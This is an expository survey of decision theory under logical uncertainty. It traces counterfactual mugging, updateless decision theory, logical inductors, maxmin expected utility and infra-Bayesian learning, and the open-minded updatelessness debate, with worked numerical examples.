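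The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one who cares only about the actual result refuses and gets nothing.

One comment under Nesov's post imagines a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, the policy of paying is better when 4,950 × (1 − *p*) is more than 10,000 × *p*, or when *p* is below about 0.33. The agent has to use this *p* even after she meets Omega, so the advice to pay depends on how good her prior is.

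### Choosing a whole policy

Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), though the name came later. He treated the world as a program that contains the agent's decision procedure. The agent asks how the whole program would turn out for each answer her procedure could give. In counterfactual mugging, her answer to "will you pay?" affects both the tails branch, where she hands over the money, and the heads branch, where Omega predicts what she would have done. She weighs both branches because she never sets the probability of heads to zero.

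McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised version that chooses a complete policy:

1. List every policy *f*, meaning every rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each policy, EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E). The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if she follows *f*, and U(E) is how good E is.
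3. Pick the policy *f*\* with the highest expected utility.
4. On observing X, take the action that *f*\* assigns to X.

An agent with two actions and ten possible observations already has 1,024 policies to compare. Once she has chosen one, she never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent scores points for predicting each draw. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball has come out. A Bayesian who conditions on each draw would give the same probabilities. The two agents act differently only when an action in one branch affects what happens in another.

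*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented policy selection as one of two recent insights that a theory for very capable AI systems might build on. The other was *logical counterfactuals*, an account of what would follow if a computation had a different output. Both are necessary when the coin is replaced with a mathematical fact.

### A digit in place of the coin

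In September 2009, Nesov did this in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega now reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, it would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would pay on "even". The value of the policy of paying depends on the credence that the agent uses to judge it:

| Credence that the digit is even | Value of paying when asked |
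|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$4,950 |
| 0.9 | +$910 |
| 0.99 | +$1 |
| 1 | −$100 |

An agent with coherent beliefs can give each side of the coin 0.5, but coherence requires her to be certain that the digit is even. If her prior is logically omniscient, it already contains the answer, so going back to it does not return her to a time of ignorance in which she would have wanted to bind herself. Standard models of agency leave this case out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates them with Alexei, a video game player who can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game will do.

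A real agent does go through a period of ignorance, so the same argument for binding herself applies. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a LessWrong post, argued that if an AI system is willing to bet on digits of pi, consistency between its earlier and later choices seems to force it to keep an unchanging "logical prior". It would then keep paying Omega even after the digit's parity had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. This is *logical updatelessness*, which extends UDT to the results of computations.

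A comment in the same discussion explains why the extension changes the problem itself. In ordinary UDT, the agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only which of them she is in, so she can evaluate a policy across the whole collection once and for all. She learns from a proof about the collection itself, including whether some of the worlds were ever possible, so the proof changes the value of every policy. The commenter leaned toward not paying in this case.

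Logical updatelessness can also make an agent lose money by continuing to act on early mistakes. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.9 that a certain digit is odd, for no good reason. Omega offers her a game. If the digit is even, she is asked to pay $900. If it is odd, she receives $200, provided she would have paid had it been even. Under her early beliefs, the policy of paying is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 900, or $90. A better-informed reasoner with a credence of 0.5 would value it at −$350. The updateless agent will still pay the $900 after calculating that the digit is even, whereas an ordinary Bayesian with the same bad prior would have stopped relying on it by then.

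### What would she have done if the digit were odd?

Omega also faces a difficulty, because it has to predict what the agent would do if a mathematical fact were false. Nesov suggested that Omega could find the part of her program that works out whether the digit is even, replace its output with the opposite answer, and run the rest.

A commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if the question were whether 0 is even, and how Omega would compute what she would do if 0 were odd. He concluded that such questions have no objective answer, and that any answer depends on how someone programmed Omega. Nesov replied that the idea is the same, but that the surgery is harder when the fact is more closely connected to everything else the agent knows. The digit of pi is an easier case because one identifiable procedure in her program supplies it.

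Omega could ask only what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, because Omega can run her program with that message as the input. But a comment on the 2012 post observes that if she checks the digit herself, she will find that the message is false, and the problem returns.

Another suggestion in that discussion was that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" are both provable, because anything follows from a false assumption. Omega could go by whichever has the much shorter proof. This works when her program is simple and the digit is hard to compute. When the digit is easy to compute, the short proof that it is odd gives both statements short proofs, so comparing them no longer shows what she would do. One reply was that an easily computed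 digit can't stand in for a fair coin anyway, since an agent who already knew it would never have wanted to commit herself.

Participants in a 2013 MIRI workshop tried to define a logical prior directly. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt, which scored each complete theory by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency check, so a theory with a few errors still scored well. Each statement received the score of the highest-scoring theory that contained it. Like the other attempts, this one had trouble when Omega had to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

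### No prior to go back to

Garrabrant induction introduced a new kind of agent, the *logical inductor*, whose beliefs come from a market of traders. It can assign sensible odds to a distant digit of pi, so it has the uncertainty that counterfactual mugging requires. But because it does not update by conditioning, it has no single prior from which to choose a policy.

Eisenstat's reasoner does have such a prior, but before she has seen any theorems, her credences depend mostly on the weights of individual sentences. So she would have to choose her policy using very crude beliefs.

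Garrabrant tried to get a better prior from a *universal inductor*, a variant of a logical inductor that is given no theorems and whose credences at every stage form a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. It can be applied to arithmetic by assigning each sentence a place in the string and conditioning on the theorems. Garrabrant's agent had two parts. One proved theorems, and the other chose a policy that assigned an action to every possible batch of theorems. It chose the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal inductor, and only then did the agent look at which theorems it had proved.

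The construction failed because a universal inductor can predict pi without the axioms of arithmetic. A short program prints the digits of pi forever. A program that prints them correctly up to some distant place and then changes one must also specify that place. If that takes 20 extra bits, the program gets roughly a millionth of the weight. The inductor is therefore almost certain that a string that begins like pi will continue like pi. At odds of a million to one against the digit being odd, a chance at Omega's $10,000 is worth about a cent, so the agent refuses to pay. Garrabrant wanted an agent that was updateless about what a computation would output, but he had made one that was updateless about which theory the string described.

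*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this behaviour may not be a failure. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0, and the universal inductor can already predict the digit. If the digit is 0, the agent adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts a policy of paying, because it is almost sure it will never have to, and collects the $2.

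That result depends on Omega using the agent's real beliefs when it imagines the other digit. If Omega instead alters those beliefs directly, two agents who behave identically in reality can get different rewards. Suppose the digit is 1. One agent computes it in roundabout ways that Omega's alterations miss. In Omega's imagined world, this agent still believes that the digit is 1, finds the request for money odd, and pays. The other agent uses standard methods, which Omega does alter, so in the imagined world it believes that the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair because Omega rewards details of how an agent thinks rather than what it does.

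### Garrabrant's two obstacles

By 2017, Garrabrant had stated these difficulties more generally in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. One obstacle concerns actions that an agent never takes. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it estimates the value of each option from the market's prices. A rich trader in the market bets that the agent will get nothing *if* it takes the $10. The agent believes this and takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the bet is void, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet next time. The market gets no evidence about the $10, and the agent's pessimism about it can last forever.

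The usual remedy is to make the agent try each action at random on a small fraction of occasions. This corrects the belief about the $10, but an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try something disastrous. Random trials can also mislead the agent about the effect of choosing an action. Suppose there is a much larger reward for being *predicted* to take the $5, and the predictor cannot foresee the random trials. During a trial, taking the $10 earns more and leaves the prediction unchanged. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 nearly always, and it loses the large reward once the predictor comes to expect this.

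The other obstacle is the lack of updatelessness about computations. Garrabrant's example uses a bit that the agent has computed and a powerful predictor has not. Again the agent takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1, which is worth $57.50 on average. But when the bit is 0, the agent can't get the reward, so it takes the $10. When the bit is 1, it also takes the $10, because it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. It therefore gets only $10 in either case.

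Keeping a secret has the same structure. Someone who sometimes says "no comment" when she has nothing to hide accepts a small social disadvantage so that saying it doesn't reveal when she does have a secret. A poker player does something similar by playing strong and weak hands alike. An agent using ordinary UDT chooses the right policy in all these cases, but only if it has a prior from before it knew the bit.

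Later in 2017, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant gave one reason why the mathematical version is so much harder. A logically omniscient agent never becomes cleverer, so it can write down a simple policy at the start for all its later selves to follow blindly. An agent that learns mathematics does become cleverer, and its first self cannot store a full table of instructions for its later selves. A table with a row for each possible combination of parities of 100 digits would have more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows. The first self has to hand control to a more powerful successor that it does not understand, which is also the position of a person who builds a powerful AI system.

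### How early to choose

Demski tried two ways around the missing prior. In May 2017, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, he proposed judging a strategy by its average result over a long sequence of similar problems. If Omega plays the game with one digit of pi after another, paying earns an average of about $4,950 a round, even though the parity of every digit is fixed. The weakness is that the result depends on which sequence someone chooses, much as it would depend on the choice of a prior. If the sequence includes only rounds where the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time.

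His second proposal, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), uses an early state of a logical inductor as if it were the prior. It works as follows:

1. Run the inductor for a small number of stages, *f*(*n*).
2. Use its credences at that point to choose a policy, which is a program that takes a later state of the inductor as its input and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor on to stage *n*, and apply the policy to its credences there.

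If the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*), paying Omega is the better choice under the early credences, so the agent pays. For everyday decisions, the policy can be "do whatever is best under the later credences". An agent that distrusts its early beliefs can therefore leave most of the thinking to its later self and commit in advance only when doing so helps.

But the agent still relies on its early beliefs to judge where binding helps, and those beliefs may be very early. Demski suggests the logarithm of *n* as a possible *f*. With logarithms to base 2, an inductor that will run for a million stages chooses its policy after 20. To choose after 100 stages, it would have to run for about 10<sup>30</sup> stages. In one of Demski's cases, a gardener inspects an agent's code and switches the agent on only if it will plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers tiresome but prefers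 it to not existing. To see the benefit of planting flowers, the agent must choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists.

He called the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose *f*. An agent that stops too early commits itself based on chaotic beliefs, and one that stops too late already knows the facts it needed to ignore. The boundary between too early and too late is often unclear, as when Omega's coin is whether a large number is prime, a case Demski also raised. Suppose Omega names a 50-digit odd number N that is in fact composite. It asks for $100 if N is composite, and would have paid $10,000 if N were prime.

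| What the agent has taken into account | Credence that N is prime | Value of paying when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | +$4,950 |
| Primes are rare among 50-digit numbers | about 1/115 | −$12 |
| N is also odd | about 2/115 | +$76 |
| A complete test shows that N is composite | 0 | −$100 |

The recommended policy changes three times as the agent learns more. Paying based on the first row seems foolish, since anyone who knew a little about primes would have used that knowledge. An agent that refuses based on the last row is acting as an ordinary agent would and has given up updatelessness altogether.

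In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier state of the inductor couldn't decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto answered that each extra layer protects the agent from learning too much, but gives more control to its earliest and silliest beliefs. He thought no general solution exists, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it should use. That seems right for an agent that has no idea what kinds of bargains it will face. Demski noted that an agent that ignores too much may surrender control to beings that don't exist, while one that learns too much may miss chances to cooperate.

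In another case, no choice of *f* seems to help. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses only as one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0, it would never cross on purpose, so any crossing would be a random trial and would yield 0. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner who can prove that a proof of a claim would make it true can prove the claim itself. So the agent eventually proves that crossing yields 0 and stays put. A slow-growing *f* only delays this. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it worked.

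*Doubts about Updatelessness* partly answers the question of how much the agent should learn before it chooses a policy. Suppose Omega's game offers a $2 reward if a bit is 1 and asks for a $1 payment if it is 0. A second bit, which the agent may look at first, matches the first 75 percent of the time. Committing to pay without looking is worth 50 cents on average. Looking, and then committing to pay only if the second bit is 1, is worth 62.5 cents, as long as Omega holds the second bit fixed when it imagines the first one coming out differently. The agent should therefore learn everything that Omega holds fixed and choose its policy before learning anything else.

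By this rule, the agent in the prime-number game should use the rarity of primes and the fact that N is odd, and commit to paying. The rule is harder to apply to a half-finished test of whether N is prime, because Omega might keep the intermediate results or change them to fit, depending on how it imagines false mathematics, and the agent may have no way to find out which.

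## 1989 to 2026: pessimism as the worst case over several distributions

An updateless agent has to choose its whole policy using one early prior, however crude. Under an older idea from economics, an agent instead keeps several probability distributions and judges each option by whichever one makes that option look worst.

### The maxmin rule

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns with 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds only black and red balls, in unknown proportion. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B. No single probability distribution explains this, because it would have to give each colour in urn B a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must sum to one.

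Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that people know too little about urn B to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility* because the person picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald had recommended a similar rule in 1950 for problems without a known prior.

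A hard arithmetic claim is a lot like urn B. Let D again be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and suppose a reasoner's set contains every credence in D from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone offers her $1 tickets for 50 cents each.

| Option | Value at P(D) = 0.3 | Value at P(D) = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket on D | −20 cents | +20 cents | −20 cents |
| Buy a ticket on not-D | +20 cents | −20 cents | −20 cents |
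| Buy both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She strictly prefers to turn down each ticket when it is offered on its own. No single distribution would make her strictly prefer to reject both. She would want the ticket on D if her credence were above 0.5, want the other ticket if it were below 0.5, and be indifferent at exactly 0.5. The rule gives her separate buying and selling prices for D, 30 and 70 cents, which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's framework also allows.

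This behaviour breaks *independence*, a standard axiom of decision theory. If two options are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with the same third option should leave them equally good. She values a ticket on D and a ticket on not-D at 30 cents each. If each is mixed with a ticket on D, the first mixture is a ticket on D, worth 30 cents, but the second pays 50 cents for certain. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore required independence only when the third option pays the same whatever happens. They added an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. They proved that a person satisfies these two axioms and some more ordinary ones exactly when she follows the maxmin rule for some closed, convex set of distributions. (A convex set includes every weighted average of its members.) Unless she is indifferent between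 all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely.

The rule does not by itself allow for ignorance of mathematics. If every distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, they all assign D the same probability, and the range from 0.3 to 0.7 disappears. To keep that range, the reasoner needs a separate theory of logical uncertainty, something like Hacking's personally possible worlds. The set of distributions then adds caution to that theory.

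### A worst case that picks one prior

Scott Garrabrant used a worst case for a different purpose, to choose a single coherent prior. In his proposal, the reasoner announces a probability for every sentence, and an adversary then picks the model of her axioms that gives her the lowest score. Each sentence A has a weight μ(A), and the weights sum to 1. For a model M, her score is

Σ μ(A) log<sub>2</sub> P(A) over the sentences true in M, plus Σ μ(A) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − P(A)) over the sentences false in M.

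A perfect score is 0. Someone who gives every sentence probability 1/2 scores −1 whatever the adversary does. Garrabrant proved that exactly one assignment of probabilities achieves the best worst-case score, and that this assignment is coherent.

A small example shows why this leads to coherence. Suppose three sentences have equal weight and the axioms imply that exactly one is true but leave open which. Assigning each a probability of 1/2 gives a score of −1 in every model. Assigning each 1/3 gives about −0.918 in every model, an improvement of 0.082. Garrabrant proved in general that an assignment is incoherent exactly when some other assignment beats it by at least a fixed margin in all models. The largest such margin therefore measures incoherence, as the rates of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane do, but without using stakes.

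Once the reasoner has her prior, she bets like any other Bayesian. If it gives probability 0.5 to a sentence that the axioms leave open, she will buy a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if the sentence is true. She would also buy one on its negation at the same price. A maxmin reasoner whose probabilities for the sentence range from 0.3 to 0.7 would refuse both tickets.

Garrabrant's prior doesn't help with unfinished computations, though. The adversary can choose only among models of the axioms, so any doubt about a theorem lowers the score with no benefit. The best prior is therefore certain of every theorem, and no program can compute it. Garrabrant thought his prior was not nearly as good as either version of Demski's.

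### Infra-Bayesianism

In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who had earlier tried to extend Eisenstat's prior, began to publish *infra-Bayesianism*, a larger theory based on sets of distributions. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel wanted to drop this assumption because an agent that is part of the world, alongside others as complex as itself, cannot hold an exact description of that world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy said that a Bayesian agent can work only with hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, so it is in effect wrongly certain that the world is that simple.

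Her example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest are too complex to predict. A single distribution must also assign probabilities to those other bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions on which every second bit is 0, which places no constraint on the other bits. The agent gives each hypothesis an ordinary prior weight and values an option at the weighted average of its worst cases under each hypothesis. Suppose it gives 0.6 to the hypothesis just described and 0.4 to one on which all the other bits are 1. A $1 ticket on one of those bits being 1 is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1, or 40 cents, and a ticket on its being 0 is worth nothing.

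Conditioning every distribution in the set on new evidence is the obvious way to learn, but it can make a maxmin agent abandon its own plans. Suppose the reasoner with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 pays 45 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if a fair coin lands heads and D is true, or if it lands tails and D is false. Every distribution in her set gives the ticket a one-half chance of winning, so she values it at 50 cents. Then she sees the coin land heads. The ticket now wins only if D is true, so its worst-case value is 30 cents, and she sells it for 35. If the coin had landed tails, the ticket would have won only if D was false, and she would have sold it for 35 cents too. She loses 10 cents either way, and a bookie could arrange this without knowing anything about pi. Seeing the coin widened her range of probabilities for the ticket winning, an effect statisticians call *dilation*.

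Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to keep track of the branches that did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple version of the rule. Each member of the set now consists of a distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a fixed amount *b*, and it values an option *f* at λE<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*. When the agent learns L, it does two things to every member:

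1. It deletes the outcomes in which L is false, without scaling up the rest.
2. It adds to *b* the expected value of what it would have received in the deleted outcomes.

It then rescales the whole set so that a sure $0 is worth $0 and a sure $1 is worth $1, which does not change how it ranks its options. Here is the calculation for the ticket after the coin lands heads, before rescaling:

| Credence in D | Keeping the ticket, from the heads branch | Fixed amount, from the tails branch | Total |
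|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 cents | 35 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.7 | 35 cents | 15 cents | 50 cents |

A low credence in D lowers the ticket's value after heads but raises the value it would have had after tails, so keeping the ticket is worth 50 cents in the worst case. Selling it for 35 cents contributes half that price, or 17.5 cents. Adding the 15 cents from the second row gives a worst case of only 32.5 cents, so she keeps the ticket.

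The fixed amounts in the table assume that she would also have kept the ticket after tails. The update therefore depends on what she would have done in a situation she now knows did not arise, much as in updateless decision theory. In counterfactual mugging, the same rule adds half of Omega's $10,000 to the value of paying, so the agent pays. Kosoy claims that an agent that plays such games repeatedly converges to the policy that updateless decision theory recommends, provided that its prior contains a suitable hypothesis and that it is not punished for what it would do in situations that have probability zero. The second condition seems to be a problem when Omega's coin is a digit of pi, because the wrong parity has probability zero for anyone who accepts the axioms and works out their consequences.

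### Results of computations as observations

Kosoy treats mathematics as part of the environment. In what she calls *Turing reinforcement learning*, the agent can run any program on a computer, and it learns from the output as it does from any other observation. D then becomes a claim about what the computer will print, and a hypothesis can leave that output unspecified. Kosoy regards logical uncertainty as the same problem as facing a world too complex to describe, since both arise because the agent is bounded, not because it lacks information.

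In an online exchange with Kosoy, Abram Demski agreed that this plausibly deals with logical uncertainty, but he doubted that infra-Bayesianism "respects logic", meaning that it gives probability 1 to tautologies, or probability 0 to contradictions, at least when the proofs are short enough. Kosoy asked for a scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski had none and did not claim that one existed. He objected that an agent might come to handle a problem like the troll on the bridge simply by discarding hypotheses that did badly, which would teach us nothing about how to reason through it.

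They also disagreed about what makes a change of belief rational. Demski thought that a person can sleep on a question and reasonably wake up with a firmer view, even if she can't name anything she learned. Kosoy replied that the results of computations are the hidden evidence in such cases. She questioned the standard behind Garrabrant induction, asking why an agent should care about traders who could exploit it if its environment contains none. Demski accepted this as a weakness of the market approach but thought it had produced too many good results to give up. He suspected that some broader theory contains both approaches, perhaps a market with separate prices for buying and selling. The maxmin reasoner's prices of 30 and 70 cents have this form.

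Kosoy seems right that Turing reinforcement learning lets an agent represent its doubt about D, but the framework doesn't specify how wide that doubt should be before the program finishes. Demski also observed that the abstract theory, like Bayesian theory, doesn't account for the computation its own updates require. Kosoy hoped for efficient algorithms with proven guarantees, but said that even Bayesians had them only for very limited classes of hypotheses, such as environments with few states.

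Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connect sets of distributions to unfinished computation more directly. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a version of Solomonoff induction. Some of the programs that AIXI consults stop making predictions, and no algorithm can remove them all in advance. Suppose that programs with a total weight of 0.3 predict that the next bit is 1, programs with a weight of 0.3 predict 0, and the remaining 0.4 print nothing more. The probabilities then sum to only 0.6. Researchers have often read the missing 0.4 as the agent's chance of dying, but the predictions can also be rescaled to 0.5 each. Wyeth and Hutter propose reading the 0.4 as ignorance, which allows any distribution that gives each bit at least 0.3. The probability of a 1 can then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the agent plans for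 the worst case in that range.

This has a computational advantage, because under suitable conditions, including nonnegative utilities, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below. Suppose the agent has run the programs only briefly, and some that seemed silent turn out to be slow. If the weights rise to 0.45 for a 1 and 0.35 for a 0, the value of a $1 ticket on 1 rises from 30 cents to 45, and the value of a ticket on 0 rises from 30 cents to 35. More computation can raise these values but never lower them, whereas the rescaled probability of a 1 can rise and then fall. An agent that has to act before its computations finish therefore has a reliable lower bound, although it can't tell how far the bound is from the final value. After conditioning, the value often can't be approximated from below, but a policy that is optimal at the start almost surely remains optimal, so the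 agent can plan once and keep to its plan.

### Caution only at the moment of choice

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2020 that an agent could have ordinary Bayesian beliefs and use the worst case only when choosing how to act. Their agent is an idealised *reinforcement learner*, which learns to maximise a reward, and it conditions a prior over models of the world. It takes the most probable models in order until their total probability passes a threshold, then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. If three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 includes the first two and a threshold of 0.95 includes all three. The agent avoids untried actions, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often.

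This agent has unlimited computing power and so no unfinished computations, but a bounded reasoner could copy its method. Suppose she gives D a credence of 0.5 and uses a threshold of 0.99. She then considers both parities and values a ticket on D at zero, because it pays nothing if the digit is odd. After three independent programs, each 90 percent reliable, have all printed *even*, her credence in D is about 0.999. She now considers only the even case and values the ticket at a full dollar. The set of cases she considers narrows automatically as her posterior does, but her price jumps from zero to a dollar.

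Her credences are coherent throughout, yet at the start she would pay nothing for a ticket on either D or not-D. Whether this counts as incoherence depends on what credences are. If they are betting prices, as in the classic argument for coherence, hers are incoherent because they sum to 0 instead of 1. If they are beliefs that guide action together with a separate rule for caution, they are coherent. Infra-Bayesians can't use this defence as easily, because they represent belief with the set of distributions itself.

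### Where the sets come from, and what they cost

A critic can ask why the range for D should run from 0.3 to 0.7. Someone who can't justify a credence of 0.5 is unlikely to find it easier to justify two endpoints. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't answer the critic, because it identifies the set of distributions that a person's preferences reveal, not the set she ought to have.

The usual reply is that a single prior is at least as arbitrary. Aryal and colleagues illustrate it with a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or *arms*, with unknown payoffs. Arm 1 pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents per round. A Bayesian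 has to add a prior, and the choice of arm depends on that prior. But a uniform prior also leads to arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The reply is most convincing when the limits on the probabilities are given, as they are here, but nobody supplies such limits for a digit of pi. Wyeth and Hutter's set gets its endpoints from the programs that have produced an answer so far, but these endpoints depend on each program's initial weight.

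The effect of pessimism also depends on which outcomes the worst case includes. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step, and a risky one pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before it pays. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the ending is interpreted as death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for always playing safe. If it is interpreted as ignorance of what follows, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because the example allows no smaller reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the pessimistic agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter concede that their reading "does not inherently justify pessimism in the face of ignorance".

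Caution also gives up gains. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally costs $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent judges policies by their worst case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world. The table gives the median *regret*, or shortfall from the best policy for the actual world.

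| | Bayesian with accurate prior | Bayesian with badly wrong prior | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent of worlds risky | 9.6 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 99 percent of worlds safe | 0.4 | not tested | 39.6 |

In the safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 amounts to pulling the worse arm 99 times. One can defend this regret as insurance against a bad prior, but a single, moderately pessimistic prior would have given much the same protection with much the same regret in safe worlds. The Bayesian who did so badly had given risky worlds a probability of only 1 percent. The reported regrets imply that the trap goes off about 1 percent of the time, so that in a risky world it costs about $10 per pull on average. The better-paying arm gains only 40 cents per pull, so a Bayesian who had found that arm would avoid it if she gave risky worlds any probability above 4 percent.

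The third common complaint is that the sets may never narrow. In the experiment with the hostile process, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has given a higher reward in every round so far. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the process might be making arm 1 look attractive to punish the agent for switching. That caution is reasonable against an opponent, but no opponent chooses the digits of pi. A reasoner who gives every digit its own separate range from 0.3 to 0.7 would learn nothing about the next digit from a million computed ones, whereas Garrabrant induction would learn the frequency.

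Infra-Bayesians answer that an agent learns by comparing hypotheses, even if each hypothesis permanently leaves something unspecified. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that in a large class of bandit problems, total regret over T rounds can be kept to the order of √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the approach to more general decisions. Neither paper showed that a learner could do this with a feasible amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves nearly the same rate in one special case.

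The simpler of their two algorithms enlarges a set rather than narrowing one. It starts with a very small guess about which average outcomes each arm allows, and picks the arm with the best worst case under that guess. If the observed average falls outside the guess, the algorithm enlarges the guess to include it. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically. The learner doesn't have to discover options that an adversary has but never uses.

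The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. In the example with the hostile process, that person can count on 40 cents a round from arm 2. An agent that stayed with arm 2 and earned 40 cents a round would therefore have no regret by this standard, even if arm 1 would have paid 70 cents every time.

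Small changes to the special case also make the problem intractable. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, finding the arm with the best worst case is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. An agent that relies on the worst case because it cannot finish its other computations may therefore be unable to compute the worst case.

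## 2023 to 2026: the charge that updatelessness demands too much consistency

An updateless agent relies permanently on its prior, and an agent that plans for the worst case relies on its set of priors. Either the prior or the set can omit a possibility that nobody had thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) asked what an updateless agent should do when such a possibility occurs to it. Others later disputed how long early beliefs should bind an agent. By 2025, Cole Wyeth was arguing that updatelessness takes the Bayesian ideal of consistency too far.

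### A possibility missing from the prior

A board game player can assign a probability to a rule only if she has at least heard a rumour of it. Macé and colleagues worried about agents that commit themselves while their priors still leave out many possibilities they have never considered. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought much.

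In their example, Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her whole policy. The predictor moves first, and either swerves or *dares*, which means driving straight on. Alice sees its move and responds. She gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. The predictor dares if Alice would swerve on seeing it dare, and swerves if she would dare regardless. An updateless Alice therefore commits to daring.

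Now suppose that some predictors are crazy and dare whatever her policy is.

| Alice's response to a dare | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if P(crazy) = 0.05 | Average if P(crazy) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if her prior probability that the predictor is crazy is above 0.1. At first she hasn't thought of crazy predictors, so she commits to daring and expects the predictor to swerve. The possibility occurs to her only after the predictor dares. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new idea and keeps to her plan. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior she should have had and follows the policy it favours, so she swerves if she settles on 0.5.

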